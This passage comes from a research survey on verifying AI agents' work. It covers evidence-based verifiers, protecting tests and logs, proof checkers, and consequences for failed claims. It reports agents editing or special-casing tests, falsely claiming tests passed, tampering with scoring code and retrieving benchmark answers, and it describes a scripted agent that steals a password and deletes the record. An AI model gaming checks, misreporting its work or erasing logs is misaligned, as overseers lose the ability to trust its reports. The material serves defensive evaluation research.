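On one FrontierMath problem, the agent's first answer differed from the correct one by about one part in 10<sup>15</sup>, too little for an ordinary numerical check to detect. The verifier refuted the answer by mathematical analysis, and the agent corrected it.

These gains took about ten times the running time. Each agent attempted each task only once. No agent got the same extra time without the verifier, so some of the improvement could come from working longer. Choosing among finished runs took tens of minutes of checking per run, although producing a run took about three minutes.

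The verifier chose wrongly on six tasks, which fall into three pairs. In the first pair, it verified a failing run because it had checked the agent's result against something the agent had produced. One of these tasks was to recover a database, and the verifier used the agent's own repaired database as the standard. The evidence had the right basis, since it came from the delivered state, but the agent had written that state. The two-level scale has a gap here, because "delivered state" covers both facts the agent couldn't influence and files it produced.

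In the second pair, the verifier refuted the only passing run by reading the task too literally. One task named three software packages that a program could use, and the verifier rejected a correct program for also importing `sys`, which comes with Python. In the last pair, the decisive checks couldn't run. One needed an image model that the verifier's sandbox (its isolated test environment) couldn't run, so every candidate remained unverified.

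A stronger model fixed some mistakes but not others. In one run of the ranking task, the agent ranked the documents wrongly. With gpt-5.6-luna, the verifier checked the delivered line against the agent's own ranking and accepted it. With gpt-5.6-terra, the verdict was only "partial", because the obligations covered the contents of the record and the file but not whether the ranking was right. But both models accepted the repaired database and rejected the program that imported `sys`.

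### Evidence with an address

A simpler design drops the graph and requires a type and a location for every piece of evidence. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru et al., 2026) presents Sauron, a verifier that grades an agent's work against a list of criteria. One model, the investigator, searches the final state and the record. For each fact it cites, it submits the claim, one of twelve evidence types, and a *locator* that specifies where the evidence is. A separate component then fetches the material from that location, so the investigator's summary never replaces the source.

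| Example of a claim | Evidence type | What the locator must give |
|---|---|---|
| The stored savings goal is $20,000 | Value in the final state | The path to the stored value |
| The agent looked up the account before reporting the total | Order of events | Exactly two entries in the record |
| The agent never called the payment tool | Absence of a tool call | The tool's name, checked against every recorded call |
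| The saved total differs from the bank's figure | Disagreement between record and state | A place on each side |

Code compares exact values. If a claim needs interpretation, a model is given only the claim and the cited material and checks whether the material fully supports the claim. The verifier rejects any claim whose source it can't retrieve. Either verdict on the criterion, "met" or "unmet", needs at least one verified claim to support it.

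On 2,586 human-graded criteria from 100 personal-assistant tasks, Sauron scored 0.96 on a measure that combines missed failures and false alarms. The best existing verifier, Gandalf, scored 0.92 with the same model and cost 30% more. Sanayei and colleagues also planted faults in 637 recorded runs, such as a claim of an action that the agent never took. Sauron detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the matching clean runs. Even with the full record, Gandalf detected 74% and raised false alarms on 7%. All the runs in both tests came from one agent, which was not trying to fool the verifier.

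Removing access to the record lowered Sauron's score by 0.15. Removing the independent check of each claim lowered it by only 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%. So most of the benefit comes from access to the record, and checking the investigator's claims adds a little more. This suggests that access to the delivered environment may also explain much of Agent-as-a-Verifier's lead.

Sauron's grades differed from the human graders' on 65 criteria. Its interpretation of the criterion was stricter in 48 of those cases, and 62 of the 65 differences were about the criterion's meaning rather than the evidence. Agent-as-a-Verifier's overly literal refutations are the same kind of error. Evidence rules can't fix it because they apply only after someone has decided what the criterion or claim requires.

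### Fixed gates

The cheapest design uses no model to check anything. Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, tested it on explanations of credit-card recommendations. A conventional program calculates the best cards for a customer and stores its findings as numbered, typed items of evidence. A language model then writes the explanation as a series of claims, and declares each claim's type and the evidence, names and numbers it uses. Every claim has to pass four gates:

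1. The cited evidence exists.
2. The declared names are on the list of allowed names.
3. The declared numbers exactly match allowed ones.
4. The evidence is of the kind that this type of claim requires.

The fourth gate is closest to Sun and colleagues' basis. A claim that one card beats another must cite the item recording the winner in that spending category, and a claim that a card is worth its annual fee must cite the break-even calculation. A real number from the wrong item isn't enough. Checking a typical set of 14 claims takes about nine millionths of a second.

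Claims that failed went back to the model once, with the error messages. The table shows the results when the model had the full evidence:

| Model | Claims passing at first | After one repair | Accepted claims per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.7% | 28.0% | 1.60, then 1.74 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40.1% | 41.3% | 4.29, then 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 54.3% | 7.15, then 6.67 |

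For Llama and Sonnet, the share of passing claims rose slightly while the number of accepted claims fell. Rewarding a high pass rate alone may therefore lead to less informative explanations.

After the repair, at least 97% of each model's failing claims failed the fourth gate, and the original instructions had never told the models which evidence each type of claim needed. Of 139 such failures that Gupta examined, 138 cited evidence of the wrong kind. The low rates therefore don't mean that most of the claims were false. The rule itself still seems reasonable, because at least two of three human raters agreed with 22 of 25 sampled rejections by this gate.

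Exact matching was less successful. The gates rejected 2400.0 because the allowed number was 2400.00. They also accepted a claim that mentioned a spending category not on the allowed list, because the model had declared no names, numbers or evidence for them to check. Agent-as-a-Verifier avoids this problem by refusing to verify a claim that has no obligations. VerityGate checks only what the model declares, so a pass means that those declarations are consistent with the evidence, but the sentence can still be false.

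Fixing the evidence before the model writes can prevent some errors. Kim and Hwang (2026) did this in *From Forecasts to Auditable Reports* for reports on the risk of housing deposit defaults in South Korea. A program first drew up an "evidence contract" with the forecast, the recent baseline, the main drivers and the past cases that the report was allowed to mention. Eight models wrote reports on 24 synthetic cases. When the models had only the raw data, 70.8% of the full reports gave the correct figures for whether risk was rising or falling. The contract raised this to 87.5%, and adding a fixed outline raised it to 100%.

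### When the source is silent

A claim can fail a check against a source because the source contradicts it or because the source doesn't address it. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) has an example of each, from a memo about a company's annual filing. The memo gave the average customer purchase as $89.11, but the supplied documents contained no such figure, so the claim was unverified. The memo's claim that the company had not disclosed its comparable sales growth was refuted, because the filing did disclose it.

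The second claim, that the filing disclosed no figure, is unusually hard to confirm. One disclosed figure would refute it, but confirming it requires searching the whole filing. Similarly, Sauron's rule for its own searches is that a search that finds nothing, or a view of part of a file, doesn't establish that something is absent from the rest.

Sources often neither support nor contradict a claim. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had gpt-5-mini generate roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked a random sample of 1,000, of which 567 had a matching Wikipedia page. On those subjects, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2% and didn't settle 30.5%. A verifier that had to mark every claim as either supported or false would have reported an error rate of nearly 32%.

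But the unsettled claims, which the evidence neither supports nor contradicts, may be less accurate than the rest. As the articles moved to more obscure subjects, the unsettled share rose from 4% to 43%, while the contradicted share stayed at 2% or less. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model was making more claims that the evidence couldn't settle, but not more false ones. That doesn't follow, because Wikipedia is least likely to contradict false claims about obscure subjects, so the unsettled claims could be mostly true or mostly invented.

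Verifiers sometimes accept wrong results and sometimes refute correct ones. In another run of the ranking task, Agent-as-a-Verifier refuted a correct result because no log entry showed the required package version. The entry that should have shown the version was corrupted. The stronger model's reviewer noticed that a missing entry wasn't evidence against the result and sent the check back for revision. The revised check found other entries showing that the agent had used the package successfully.

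A verifier can also make the opposite mistake and report that a source lacks enough evidence when it doesn't. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), Qwen3 answered "Not Enough Evidence" for 34% of the scientific claims labelled as supported in the reference data. Llama 3.1 did so for 24% of the supported claims and 40% of the contradicted ones. The study also tested a rule that gave this answer whenever the language model disagreed with a smaller classifier. For Qwen3, the rule corrected 11 wrong verdicts but overrode 133 right ones. Abstaining is safer than guessing, but a verifier that abstains too readily will miss contradictions in the source.

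Some systems still have to give a yes-or-no answer. If Sauron's budget runs out before it can decide on a criterion, it marks the criterion "unmet" and adds a flag showing that evidence was missing. *VeriCUA* (2026), a verifier for agents that operate computers, can answer "abstain" instead. Marking undecided criteria "unmet" suits a decision about whether to accept the work, where doubt should count against it. It would be misleading as a measure of how often the agent fails, unless someone counts the flagged cases separately.

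*AgentEval* (Gao, 2026) reports the success rate as a range, counting every unresolved case as a failure at the lower end and as a success at the upper end. In 30 completed runs of agents on tasks such as refunds, 23 met their obligations, two violated them and five were unresolved, which gives a range of 77% to 93%. Leaving out the unresolved runs would give 92%, close to the top of the range. A proven violation remains a violation even if other evidence is missing. For example, paying the wrong customer is a violation whatever the refund amount.

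## Keeping the test, the source and the record out of the generator's reach

Agent-as-a-Verifier accepted a failed database recovery because it compared the agent's result with a database that the agent had repaired. The comparison itself was sound, but the agent had produced both the result and the reference. A generator that can edit a test, look up the expected answer or rewrite a log can get a pass in much the same way, and simple arithmetic shows that such a pass is weak evidence of correctness.

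Suppose the chance that a piece of work is right is 0.6 before anyone checks it, and that right work passes the test 95% of the time. If *f* is the false-pass rate, Bayes' rule gives the chance that work is right once it has passed:

> P(right | pass) = (0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × *f*)

If wrong work passes the test 10% of the time, a pass raises confidence that the work is right from 0.6 to about 0.93. If the generator can influence the test and wrong work passes 80% of the time, a pass raises it only to 0.64. A failure also becomes less informative, because less wrong work fails and right work therefore makes up a larger share of the failures.

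| Wrong work that passes | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| 95% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The generator doesn't have to cheat every time to do this damage. Suppose a test misses 10% of wrong work, and the generator fakes a pass for half of the wrong work the test would have caught. Then *f* is 55% and confidence after a pass is 0.72. If the faking continued, a test that missed nothing would raise that only to 0.74, whereas stopping the faking would raise it to 0.93. So it makes sense to protect a mediocre test before trying to improve it.

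### What to protect, and from what

The generator must not be able to change some parts of a check, and must not be able to read or change others. It can read a *visible test* while it works, but it never sees a *held-out test*. If the generator can read a test, it can pass by *special-casing*, which means writing code that recognises the test's inputs and returns the expected answers without solving the task.

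| Item | Protect from writing? | Protect from reading? | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance criteria | Yes | No | The generator replaces the goal with an easier one |
| Visible tests | Yes | No | It weakens or deletes a test that fails |
| Held-out tests | Yes | Yes | It special-cases them |
| Scoring code | Yes | Preferably | It makes the code report a good score for any work |
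| Reference answers | Yes | Yes | It copies them, or changes them to match its own |
| Logs | Yes | No | It removes evidence of what it did |

The verifier should also fetch its own copy of any source the generator cites, because the generator may have misquoted the passage it supplies.

The simplest protection is to make the test files read-only, so that the operating system blocks the agent from changing them. This barely hinders an honest agent. But the outcome of a test also depends on settings, helper files and the program that runs it, and an agent that can change those can make the test pass without editing it.

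*Restoring the original tests* before scoring works even if the agent has already edited them, because the verifier overwrites the agent's tests and any supporting files with its own copies. This also discards legitimate edits, so if a task changes what the program should do, whoever set the task has to supply the new tests.

*Scoring a copy in a separate environment* deals with changes outside the test files. The verifier stops the agent's environment, copies out the finished work and tests it on a clean system. This leaves behind altered tools and background programs, but the submitted code runs alongside the tests and may be able to interfere with them.

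A *pinned hash* exposes changes to a file but doesn't prevent them. A hash is a digest of a file, so any edit to the file changes the hash. If the verifier records the hashes before work starts and stores them out of the agent's reach, it can later check whether the files have changed. The documentation of lean-eval, a set of mathematical proof tasks on Reservoir's *lean eval* page, describes pinning the checking tools this way and separating the files a solver may edit from those it should leave alone.

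With a *signed log*, a program outside the agent's environment records each action and signs the entry with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the entry hasn't changed since it was signed, but not that it was accurate. The program therefore has to observe the actions itself, because signing the agent's own account of them would preserve any mistakes in it.

### Measuring cheating with impossible tasks

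To measure how often agents exploit weak protection, someone normally has to read each successful run and judge whether the agent passed honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by changing the tests to contradict the task's description and telling agents to follow the description, so any agent that passes must have cheated.

Zhong and colleagues made two versions of each task. In the *one-off* version, one expected value is wrong, so a test that required *f*(2) to be 4 might now require 5. The *conflicting* version keeps the original test and adds one that contradicts it, so *f*(2) has to be both 4 and 5. Each version has 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in software projects, and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming puzzles. For the SWE-bench tasks, they ran the known correct fix and an empty one against the altered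 tests, and discarded any task where either passed.

The models date from 2025, so their rates are no guide to how current models behave. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, 54% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks and 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench puzzles. Agents edited the tests, wrote special cases for them, changed how the program compares values so that unequal values counted as equal, or counted earlier calls so that a repeated call would return a different answer. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of the cases where they cheated. GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

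Zhong and colleagues then compared three levels of access to the SWE-bench tests:

| Access | Effect on cheating | Effect on honest work |
|---|---|---|
| Open: the agent can read and edit the tests | All four methods are available | Baseline |
| Read-only, with any edits reversed before scoring | Editing no longer works, but the other methods do | Performance stays close to that with open tests |
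| Hidden | Successful cheating falls to nearly zero | The agent solves fewer of the original, possible tasks |

Read-only access helped most with models like Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly cheated by editing the tests. Hiding the tests was bound to work well here, because an agent that can't see a wrong expected value has little chance of matching it. The result shows that hiding the tests removes the opportunity to cheat, but it doesn't show that the agents became less inclined to. The loss on honest tasks is also unsurprising, since visible tests let an agent find its own mistakes and often contain details the description omits.

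Feedback involves a similar trade-off. Letting agents resubmit after a failure raised the average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

A sensible compromise is to give the agent some read-only tests and hold back others that check the same requirements, so that special-casing the visible tests won't satisfy the rest. However, held-out tests are less useful for finding out why work is wrong. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared several ways of detecting cheating on LiveCodeBench problems and found that held-out tests improved detection only minimally. That seems plausible, because an honest mistake can also fail a held-out test, and a special case can pass if the held-out tests don't cover what it gets wrong.

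The wording of the task also affects how often agents cheat. With the loosest instructions, GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench puzzles. Telling them to stop and explain any flawed test lowered the rate to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, giving models the option to flag the problem for a human and quit reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but made much less difference for Opus 4.1.

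### A record the agent cannot edit

In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave the impossible LiveCodeBench puzzles to three newer models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. For each run, Ghosh kept a record that the agent couldn't change.

Each agent worked in its own container with no network access. It could run commands, read and write files (including the visible tests) and submit its work up to three times. A program on the host machine, outside the container, signed a record of every tool call. When the agent finished, the host stopped the container, copied out the files and ran the original, correct tests on the copy in a fresh container. The host also kept the operating system's count of network traffic.

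Ghosh applied similar protections to the research itself. Before each study, Ghosh registered the hypotheses, together with hashes of the rules, prompts and code. The software would not start a paid run if any of these had changed. Anyone with the evidence can recompute the verdicts, and all 1,275 signed verdicts in the first main study came out the same when recomputed.

| Model | One-off tasks passed | Conflicting tasks passed | All impossible tasks |
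|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 21.7% |
| Opus 5.5 | 5 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 2.8% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 1.7% |

All of these passes were special cases, and a single special case can't satisfy two contradictory tests, which explains the zeros. Sonnet cheated far more often than the smaller Haiku or the larger Opus, so the cheating rate did not simply rise or fall with the model's strength.

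The agents usually cheated early. The first study produced 55 cheats, including those in runs where the prompt warned of monitoring. Half of the cheats came by the fourth turn, and in 16 the agent wrote the special case into its first version, before running any test. The number of earlier failed test runs didn't distinguish the runs with cheats from the others. The agents seem to have read the tests, noticed the contradiction and written around it, so a monitor that waits for repeated failures would start too late. Ghosh did not preregister this analysis, but the finding is a good reason to put any warning in the prompt before work begins.

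#### One sentence in the prompt

Ghosh tried four such warnings on Sonnet, each a single sentence at the end of the prompt:

| Sentence added | Cheats on the same 60 one-off tasks | Honest passes on 30 original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 29 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript | 8 | 29 |
| A person will review the work and test results | 6 | 28 |
| The session is recorded | 6 | 29 |
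| Do not special-case the tests | 1 | 28 |

All four reductions are too large to be chance. Honest passes did not measurably fall, although with 30 tasks only a large drop would have been detectable. The plain instruction, which mentions no observer, worked best. This counts against the idea that Sonnet was just trying to avoid getting caught, but the data can't separate that explanation from the effect of being reminded of the rule.

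If the agent cheated less because it feared detection, it might still cheat where it thinks nobody is looking. To test this, Ghosh told Sonnet that the session was recorded but also gave it a second command tool, which he falsely described as private and unrecorded. With the warning, Sonnet cheated on four of 60 tasks when it had this tool and six when it didn't, compared with 24 when it had neither the warning nor the tool. It didn't use the "private" tool for any of the four cheats. The experiment would almost certainly have detected a return to the original rate, but it had only a 41% chance of detecting an increase half that size.

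Adding a sentence takes almost no effort, so it seems worth doing. But the sentence works only while the model responds to it, and Ghosh warns that the effect may not survive further training. A locked test stays in place however the model responds.

#### Disclosure

After each run, Ghosh asked the same model for a final report on what it had changed, why, and anything the user should know. The report named the special case in all 55 cheats. Sonnet and Opus had not mentioned it unprompted during any of their 52 cheats, mostly because they wrote no text for the user.

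This result is more encouraging than the false work reports described earlier, and asking for a report is clearly worthwhile. But the question encouraged disclosure, and a model trained to please its reader might give a different answer. Also, if a report discloses no problems, the user can't tell whether there were any.

Because the agents were open when asked, a model judge could identify all 55 cheats from the final reports alone. Fixed rules applied to the host's record caught only 27, because they mostly detected test values copied into the code and missed special cases written in other ways. On these tasks, the record was rarely needed to find a cheat, although Ghosh had expected it to catch cheats that the judge missed.

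#### What only the record showed

The signed record did capture events that left no trace in the final files. In three runs, Sonnet disabled the impossible test, ran the tests and then restored the original. At least one of these runs ended in a cheat. Ghosh had written that no cheat edited a test, which was true only of the delivered files.

A later pilot of 40 runs required agents to write a report file. In five runs, the agent wrote that the tests had passed when it had not yet run any. Each time, the tests then failed and the agent corrected the report, so the false claim remained only in the record of its calls. One attempt to use the network, probably an automatic check for updates, appeared only in the operating system's count.

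A record of an agent's actions can't show whether the agent was open about them. In an earlier pilot with a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, checking only the host's record would have labelled nine runs as false claims of success. In all nine, the agent admitted in its report that it had changed the contradictory test.

In many real deployments, the log is stored on the machine where the agent works. To show the danger, Ghosh wrote a script that acted as a dishonest agent. The script read a planted password, sent it out and then removed both actions from its transcript. A simple keyword checker found nothing in this transcript but caught the theft in a copy that the script couldn't reach.

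That copy was unsigned, so storing the log elsewhere was enough for detection. The signature protects against later changes, including those made by the people who run the study. When Ghosh deleted the incriminating entries from the signed record and adjusted the hashes to match, the record failed verification.

Sonnet never tampered with its transcript in the 40 pilot runs, which puts the true rate on such tasks below about 9%. It never looked at the transcript either, so the pilot shows little about what it would do if something drew its attention to the file.

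Truthgate covers only short, single-function puzzles, one developer's models and one kind of cheating. Ghosh tested the warnings properly only on Sonnet, which was also the judge. Readers cannot verify Ghosh's claim that the signing keys never left the host. On larger tasks, where there are more ways to cheat and to hide it, the record could be more useful, or the agents could be less forthcoming.

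### Protecting only part of the check

Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, examined what happens when only some of the protections are in place. Their agents trained machine-learning models to assess credit risk, classify images and recognise the sentiment of a sentence. Each workspace contained the test data and the script that calculated the score. The first step was to run scripted attacks that tried both to alter the scoring and to read the test data during training:

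| Protection | Altering the score | Reading the test data |
|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Score calculated with a clean copy kept outside | Blocked | Succeeds |
| No access to test data during training | Succeeds | Blocked |
| Both | Blocked | Blocked |

The pattern was the same in every run, as one would expect from scripts. The experiment is best read as a demonstration that the two routes need separate locks.

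Without a script, agents tried to alter the scoring code in 50% of runs and never tried to read the test data. Scoring with the clean copy prevented all successful tampering but increased running time by about 25% to 31%. For a control agent that changed nothing, both locks together added only about 2%.

The 50% figure could mean that one agent design always tampered and the other never did, since each design accounted for half of the runs and the figure was the same for both underlying models. Those models, TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B, were small and old by 2026, so their leaving the test data alone is only weak evidence that a stronger agent would do the same.

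Stronger agents do look for the answers. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain at the coding-tools company Cursor, reports this on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of bugs that developers have already fixed in public projects. A model read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8, without knowing which runs had passed, and classified each fix as worked out by the agent or retrieved. It classified the fix as retrieved in 63% of the successful runs. The agent usually found the fix on the public web, but in 9% of all runs it took the fix from the project's own history, which came with the task. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, from the coding-model developer Poolside, describes the same problem with project history.

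Cursor then removed the history before each run, restored it for scoring and blocked network access except for package downloads. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. If Opus 4.8 retrieved 63% of its successful fixes, those made up about 55% of all tasks, but its score fell by only 14 points. It probably could have fixed most of those bugs without help and looked up the fixes because they were available.

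Whether retrieving a fix is a fault depends on the claim. A retrieved fix can make "the bug is fixed" true, and a developer would often be glad that the agent found it. But it does not support "this agent can fix bugs of this kind", which is the claim that a benchmark score is used to support. Reference answers need to be hidden from the generator when the claim is about its ability, and less so when the claim is only about the work.

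### Proof checkers

Computer-checked mathematics has the strictest separation between generator and verifier. In the programming language Lean, a mathematician can write a theorem and its proof so precisely that a small program, the *kernel*, can check every step. The reader fixes the statement and the permitted *axioms*, the assumptions a proof may use without proving them. The generator supplies only the proof, which is a certificate like those produced by the certifying algorithms in the first section.

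Checking a Lean proof needs no secrecy. The proof has to cover every case of the statement, so the generator gains nothing by reading the statement, the axioms or even the kernel's code, and the only danger is that it might change one of them. A software test tries a limited number of inputs, so an agent that knows them can write special cases for them.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes increasingly strict ways to check a proof. If the author is honest, a check mark in the editor is enough for everyday work. Listing the axioms reveals whether the proof, or any result it relies on, contains a gap or an extra assumption. Replaying the finished proof through the kernel catches theorems that code has added without a check. The manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberate attempts to mislead, and it recommends a tool called Comparator for serious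 attacks.

According to the tool's documentation, Reservoir's *Comparator*, the check works as follows:

1. The reader writes the statement in a *challenge* file, leaves the proof blank and lists the permitted axioms.
2. The generator provides a *solution* file with the same statement and a proof.
3. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox and exports the result as plain data.
4. Outside the sandbox, it confirms that the statement and every definition used in it match the reader's version, that the proof uses only the permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it.

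The comparison has to include the definitions because a generator could leave a theorem's wording intact and change what one of its terms means.

The most famous proof checked in this way is that of the Riemann hypothesis, which states that all non-trivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function have real part 1/2. The function is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read.

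The next day, the communities behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. According to their announcement, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), several independent checkers accepted the proof. Some were written in other programming languages, so they are unlikely to share a bug. The checkers worked from an exported copy that couldn't run code, so nothing hidden in Alpöge's files could interfere with them.

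Unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that two comparison tools also confirmed that the theorem matches the definition already in Mathlib, and that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described their work on a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib more than a year earlier, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so the test was written by other people and was public before the proof existed.

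This leaves a person with little to check. In August 2026, Claude agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, using 29,511 theorems along the way. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* notes that the only Lean code humans wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. The agents also checked one another's intermediate statements and caught several false ones early. A false statement that they missed could not have had a valid proof, and listing the final theorem's axioms would have revealed the gap. A reader who wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore the intermediate statements and read only the one-line goal and the definitions it uses.

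That reading is still essential. Lean's manual lists other things Comparator depends on, such as the soundness of Lean's logic and the security of the sandbox, but the statement changes with each new theorem. Fermat's statement is about whole numbers, and most people can follow it. For the Riemann hypothesis, someone has to confirm that Mathlib defines the zeta function and its non-trivial zeros as mathematicians do. Mathematicians also have to read the proof if they want to understand why the hypothesis is true. Alpöge admitted to presenting the argument before mastering much of the surrounding mathematics.

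The guarantee is weaker when the generator supplies part of the statement to be proved. Some challenges leave a definition blank, for instance by asking the solver to state whether a conjecture is true or false and then prove that answer. Comparator's documentation notes that a solver could give the conjecture itself as the answer, then prove that it is equivalent to itself. The kernel would accept this proof because it is valid, even though it doesn't show whether the conjecture is true. The documentation therefore requires a further verifier, possibly a person, to examine every answer of this kind.

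## Deciding in advance what follows when a claim fails

A test result changes nothing until someone acts on it, even if nobody can tamper with the test. Suppose an agent moves a company's 80,000 customer records to a new database. It reports that every record arrived, that the company's software works with the new database, and that the old one is now safe to delete. A check then shows that 12 records are missing. The first claim is false, but someone still has to decide what to do about the other two claims, the unfinished move and the agent's next assignment. A manager who wants the project finished today may decide that 12 missing records out of 80,000 are acceptable.

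### What a consequence can fall on

| It falls on | Possible consequences | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | Remove it, weaken it or mark it unverified | "All but 12 records arrived" replaces the original |
| Claims that rest on it | Withdraw them or check them again | "Safe to delete" falls too |
| The deliverable | Block it, or return it with the witness | The old database stays, and the agent receives the 12 record numbers |
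| The generator | Lower reward, closer checks, less autonomy | The agent needs approval before its next deletion |
| The human author | A correction, a rejection, a loss of privileges | The engineer who signed the report corrects it |

Weakening a failed claim is often the fairest response, but the new, weaker claim needs its own check. If a method fails on one of five datasets, the claim that it wins on the other four is bound to fit the results that suggested it, so those results can't show whether the method would win on similar data. If a check is inconclusive, the claim should stay in the report only if it is labeled as unverified.

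A failed claim also weakens the claims that depend on it, but nobody can withdraw those without knowing which ones they are. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, describes this problem in research. A journal retracts a paper because its references were fabricated, but by then other researchers have cited the paper's claims without checking the evidence, and reviews of the field have repeated those claims.

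A scoring rule can include such a dependency from the start. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark where coding agents keep building on their own code, some steps ask the agent to make a library faster. The reward for such a step is *c* × *v*, where *c* is 1 if the library's outputs are correct and 0 otherwise, and *v* is 1 if its speedup beats a reference solution's and 0 otherwise. A library that runs ten times faster but gives wrong outputs gets no reward. The correctness check also covers functions the agent sped up in earlier steps, so the agent gets no reward for speed gained by breaking them.

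Returning a blocked deliverable with the witness gives the generator a specific failure to repair. But if the witness comes from a held-out test, the generator can then special-case it, so the verifier needs a new held-out case for the next attempt.

Consequences for people need more care than consequences for claims, because a failed check may not be the author's fault, as with half of ARATest's violations. Marking a claim as doubtful after a failed check does little damage, because anyone can remove the mark later, but suspending the author on the same evidence would be unjust. It therefore makes sense to let a program apply light, reversible consequences and require a person to confirm heavy ones.

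### Why the decision has to come first

Someone who already knows the result also knows how much trouble acting on it will cause and who will be embarrassed. A person who would have called twelve missing records unacceptable a week before the launch can find reasons on launch day why they don't matter, and can find them more easily for a colleague than for a stranger.

A consequence that nobody announced also can't influence the work. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make this point about exams in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Students would reasonably complain if the instructions mentioned a penalty for wrong answers but not its size, because they couldn't tell when a guess was worthwhile. Similarly, if the penalty is kept secret when language models are tested, one model may do best when it is small and another when it is large, and only a model that is always right can do best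 in both cases.

An unannounced penalty can still be useful for measurement. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that look up documents before answering, and deducts four points for each wrong answer without telling the providers. The scores show how the products behave as sold, but not whether they could follow a stated rule.

A rule that fixes a consequence in advance should still be changed if it turns out to be too harsh, but the change should apply only to later work. The original rule should also specify who hears appeals, since otherwise someone has to invent the procedure while looking at a particular case.

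### The arithmetic of deterrence

Suppose a generator can gain *g* from a claim it knows to be false. A check catches the claim with probability *d*, in which case the generator gets no gain and suffers a loss *L*. Its expected result is

> (1 − *d*)*g* − *dL*

which is negative only if

> *L* > *g*(1 − *d*)/*d*

If the check catches 80% of false claims, a loss equal to a quarter of the gain is enough to remove the incentive to make them. If it catches 20%, the loss has to be four times the gain, and if it catches 2%, 49 times.

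The probability *d* depends on how often anyone checks and how good the check is. If a company tests a quarter of its agents' claims with a test that catches 80% of the false ones, *d* is 0.2. Testing every claim would raise *d* to 0.8 and reduce the necessary loss to a sixteenth of its previous size.

Raising the penalty instead can also deter honest claims, because tests fail some honest work. Let *f* be the probability that a right claim fails. If an accepted right claim is also worth *g*, making one is worthwhile only while *L* is below *g*(1 − *f*)/*f*. Suppose the company's test wrongly fails 20% of the right claims it examines. Since it examines a quarter of them, *f* is 0.05, and the loss has to lie between 4*g* and 19*g*. A smaller loss makes lying worthwhile, while a larger one leaves even an honest generator better off claiming nothing. If a test fails right and wrong claims equally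 often, the two limits are equal, and no penalty can deter lying without also deterring honest claims.

All this assumes that the generator knows the claim is false and weighs the odds. Many false reports are sincere, like the one from the agent whose database set-up code discarded its own instructions. A penalty can't deter a mistake the generator doesn't know it is making, but it can make the generator less willing to claim things it is unsure of.

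### Scoring with a confidence threshold

Most tests of language models encourage guessing. If a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

Their alternative is to choose a confidence threshold *t*, put it in the instructions, and score each answer as follows:

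| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 |
| Wrong answer | −*t*/(1 − *t*) |

If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

> *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points. The paper gives the penalty as 2, but that would put the break-even point at two thirds. At 80% confidence, a model's expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should answer "I don't know".

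The threshold is also the natural place to take account of harm. If acting on a right claim does good worth *B* and acting on a wrong one does harm *H*, then acting pays only when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, so the threshold should be

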